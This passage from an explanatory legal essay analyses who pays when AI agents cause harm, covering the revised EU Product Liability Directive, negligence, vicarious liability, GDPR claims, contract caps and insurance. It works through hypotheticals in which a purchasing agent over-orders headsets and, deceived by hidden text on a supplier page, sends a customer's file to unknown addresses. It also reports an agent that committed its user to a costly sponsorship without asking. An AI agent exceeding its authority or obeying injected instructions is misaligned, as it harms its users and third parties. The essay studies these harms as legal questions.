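On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss claims added later to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that two kinds of claim can proceed: claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, and a claim that the software rejected people based on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.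 The rulings only decide which claims can continue, and Workday denies discriminating against anyone.

Omar could use only part of this idea, because Mobley relies on statutes that mention agents, while Omar would need to show that the vendor wronged him under ordinary tort law.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly defines software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered, so a vendor can't avoid the directive by running the agent on its own servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

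The manufacturer pays even if no one proves it was careless. "Manufacturer" includes a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, and one that builds an agent for its own use. If Dana's employer had written the purchasing agent itself, the employer could be the manufacturer. The AI company that supplied the language model may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

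A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, its likely interaction with other products, and cybersecurity requirements. The vendor of the purchasing agent might argue that every AI agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, so nobody can expect immunity. Omar could reasonably reply that he was entitled to expect the vendor to stop customer files from going to unknown addresses, which is possible even if the model sometimes misses hidden instructions.

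Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the vendor is no less liable because someone else wrote the hidden text.

**Evidence.** The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. Omar presents enough facts to make his claim plausible.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits of necessity and proportionality. The court can protect trade secrets and require an understandable presentation.
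3. If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect. It also does so if Omar proves an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Omar has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

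The vendor can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a vendor that never saved the model's inputs may have nothing to hand over. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult could then help Omar, but he would still need other evidence that a defect was likely.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability if a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if it was due to software, updates or missing security updates within their control. They may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though this would be hard to argue about prompt injection in 2026. The maker of the language model could argue that the defect came from the vendor's design, for example because the vendor connected the model to both web pages and private files.

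Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, which covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. A leak copies data without destroying or corrupting them. Omar could therefore claim if a defective agent wiped his private photos, but if it sent them to a stranger, he could not claim for the disclosure itself.

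The Directive also doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this limit for companies that sell AI agents. The employer therefore has no product liability claim over the unwanted headsets, and a company like PocketOS that lost its business data wouldn't have one either.

Product liability applies to the developer, who can often fix a problem for every customer at once. The economic reason, according to Gabison and Xian, is that users may be unable to detect a defect or change how the agent works. But Dana's request, the employer's permissions and the supplier's page all affected what the agent did. If the vendor had instructed customers never to connect the agent to personal data, a court might find the product safe and the employer's setup dangerous. An employer that substantially modifies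 the agent outside the vendor's control and then puts it into service can itself count as the manufacturer.

### The December 2026 deadline

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so which rules apply depends on the product's date rather than the accident's. Dana's purchasing agent was already in use on 8 December, so it would fall under the old rules, which don't expressly mention software. The new rules could apply to an identical agent that the vendor first released a day later.

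EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the position in late summer:

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Complete | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
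| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries have since made progress. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest along of the countries with drafts. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German rules as covering apps and AI systems from 9 December.

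If a country misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, victims there normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

The national laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland will still deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finnish and Swedish drafts make the presumption for difficult cases easier to trigger, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

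### Claims that need proof of fault

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove fault when an AI system harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving such rules. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

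Kokalari's reply doesn't help Omar much, because the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce. But the critics sometimes overlook how much the revised Product Liability Directive already does. Their case is strongest on the losses the Directive excludes and on harm before release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new act to cover testing and development. Under the existing Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to harm during testing.

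### Control, authorization and deviation from the task

Yao proposes dividing liability according to where an AI agent departed from its task. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

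For such a case, Yao asks four questions that a court could answer from the agent's logs. The headset order and the leak give different results:

| Question | 500 headsets | Omar's file |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to buy headsets | Yes, to buy headsets |
| Does the harmful step serve that goal in ordinary terms? | Yes, though in the wrong quantity | No |
| Was it within the agent's permissions? | Yes, in the ordering system | Yes, technically |
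| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, a large payment | Yes, a disclosure that affected someone else |

Yao would treat the headset order like the work of an independent contractor. Dana set the goal and the agent chose the means, so responsibility would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay would share the fault.

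The leak looks more like what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job for their own purposes and the employer is no longer vicariously liable. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a design that let the agent depart from its task without checking.

Distinguishing an unauthorised step from an abandoned task is useful, but the result for Omar is doubtful. An employee on a frolic follows a private purpose. The purchasing agent was doing its assigned work when a stranger's text deceived it, which is closer to Ben's phishing mistake, and the employer would normally pay for that. The employer also chose to give the agent access to customer records, and releasing it from liability leaves that choice out of account. Omar could still sue the employer for its own negligence, but he would then have to prove it was at fault, which vicarious liability does not require.

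The contractor comparison has the weakness Kolt warns about, because a user who specifies less also controls less. Sharing fault with users who grant blanket authority only partly solves this. Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In Omar's case, the employer could have restricted the agent's access and the vendor its outgoing messages. Both can probably pay 2,000 euros. Dana had little control over either restriction, which is a good reason not to make her pay just because the agent was working on her request.

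Yao's treatment of evidence is more convincing. The developer or deployer often controls the logs that could prove its own fault, so Yao would let courts draw adverse conclusions from missing or selective records. This would address vendors that have nothing to disclose because they saved nothing. Yao proposes the framework for US law and has not tested it against court decisions.

### Omar's claim under each route

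Assume the vendor released the agent after the new EU rules took effect, in a country that had adopted them.

| Route | Whom Omar would pursue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The employer, perhaps also the vendor | Good evidence of carelessness, but some legal systems restrict claims for pure economic loss |
| Product liability | The vendor, perhaps also the AI company | Nothing for the disclosure or the stolen money |
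| Vicarious liability for a careless human employee | The employer | Possible, with the same restriction on economic loss |
| Vicarious liability for the AI agent | The employer | A court would have to extend existing law |
| Data protection law | The employer | Probably his best claim |

The Directive leaves data protection law untouched, including Article 82 of the EU's GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage from an infringement. A leak alone doesn't prove an infringement, but the employer would have to show that its security was appropriate. It would struggle to do so if it had given a purchasing agent unrestricted access to customers' bank details and a way to send them out. The claim doesn't depend on whether the employer had classed the agent as a workload or a delegated actor.

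If the leak caused Omar a medically recognised psychological illness, the Directive would cover the illness and resulting losses, such as missed wages. It still wouldn't cover the 2,000 euros, because the theft didn't result from the illness.

Omar's position would also change if he had given his banking password to an AI agent. According to ActuIA, the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who share their credentials with an agent would bear the losses. An agent that logs in as the user can therefore cost that user money as well as confuse an audit.

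### Contract caps and insurance

After Omar claims against the employer, the employer will try to recover its losses from its vendor. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many early disputes over AI agents to take this form. In the contract, a customer can ask the vendor to cover losses from unauthorised actions, while the vendor will try to cap its liability and require human oversight.

A cap can decide most of the outcome. Suppose the employer can't return the 450 headsets it didn't need, spends 15,000 euros investigating the leak and notifying customers, and pays Omar 2,000 euros:

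450 × 60 + 15,000 + 2,000 = 44,000 euros

If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of 12,000 euros, the employer bears at least 32,000 euros even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The cap wouldn't bind Omar, who never signed the contract. Under Article 15 of the Directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but companies have much more freedom to divide losses among themselves. Gabison and Xian regard contracts as a sensible way to do this once legislators and courts have clarified the underlying liabilities. But a small business buying on standard terms may not have the bargaining power to negotiate how losses are divided.

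Insurance can protect Omar if the defendant has run out of money, and protect the employer from one very large claim. Yao reports that insurers already sell liability cover designed for AI. Different policies may cover different parts of the same incident. A cyber policy might pay for the leak, while a liability policy generally covers claims by other people and may not pay for headsets the employer bought itself. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies for exclusions before the new EU rules apply.

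Insurers can also affect how carefully companies use AI agents. Yao suggests lower premiums for systems that confirm risky actions and keep reliable logs, because charging everyone the same would reduce the incentive to be careful. A discount for a spending limit enforced by the ordering system might give Dana's employer a more immediate reason to set one than the prospect of a lawsuit.
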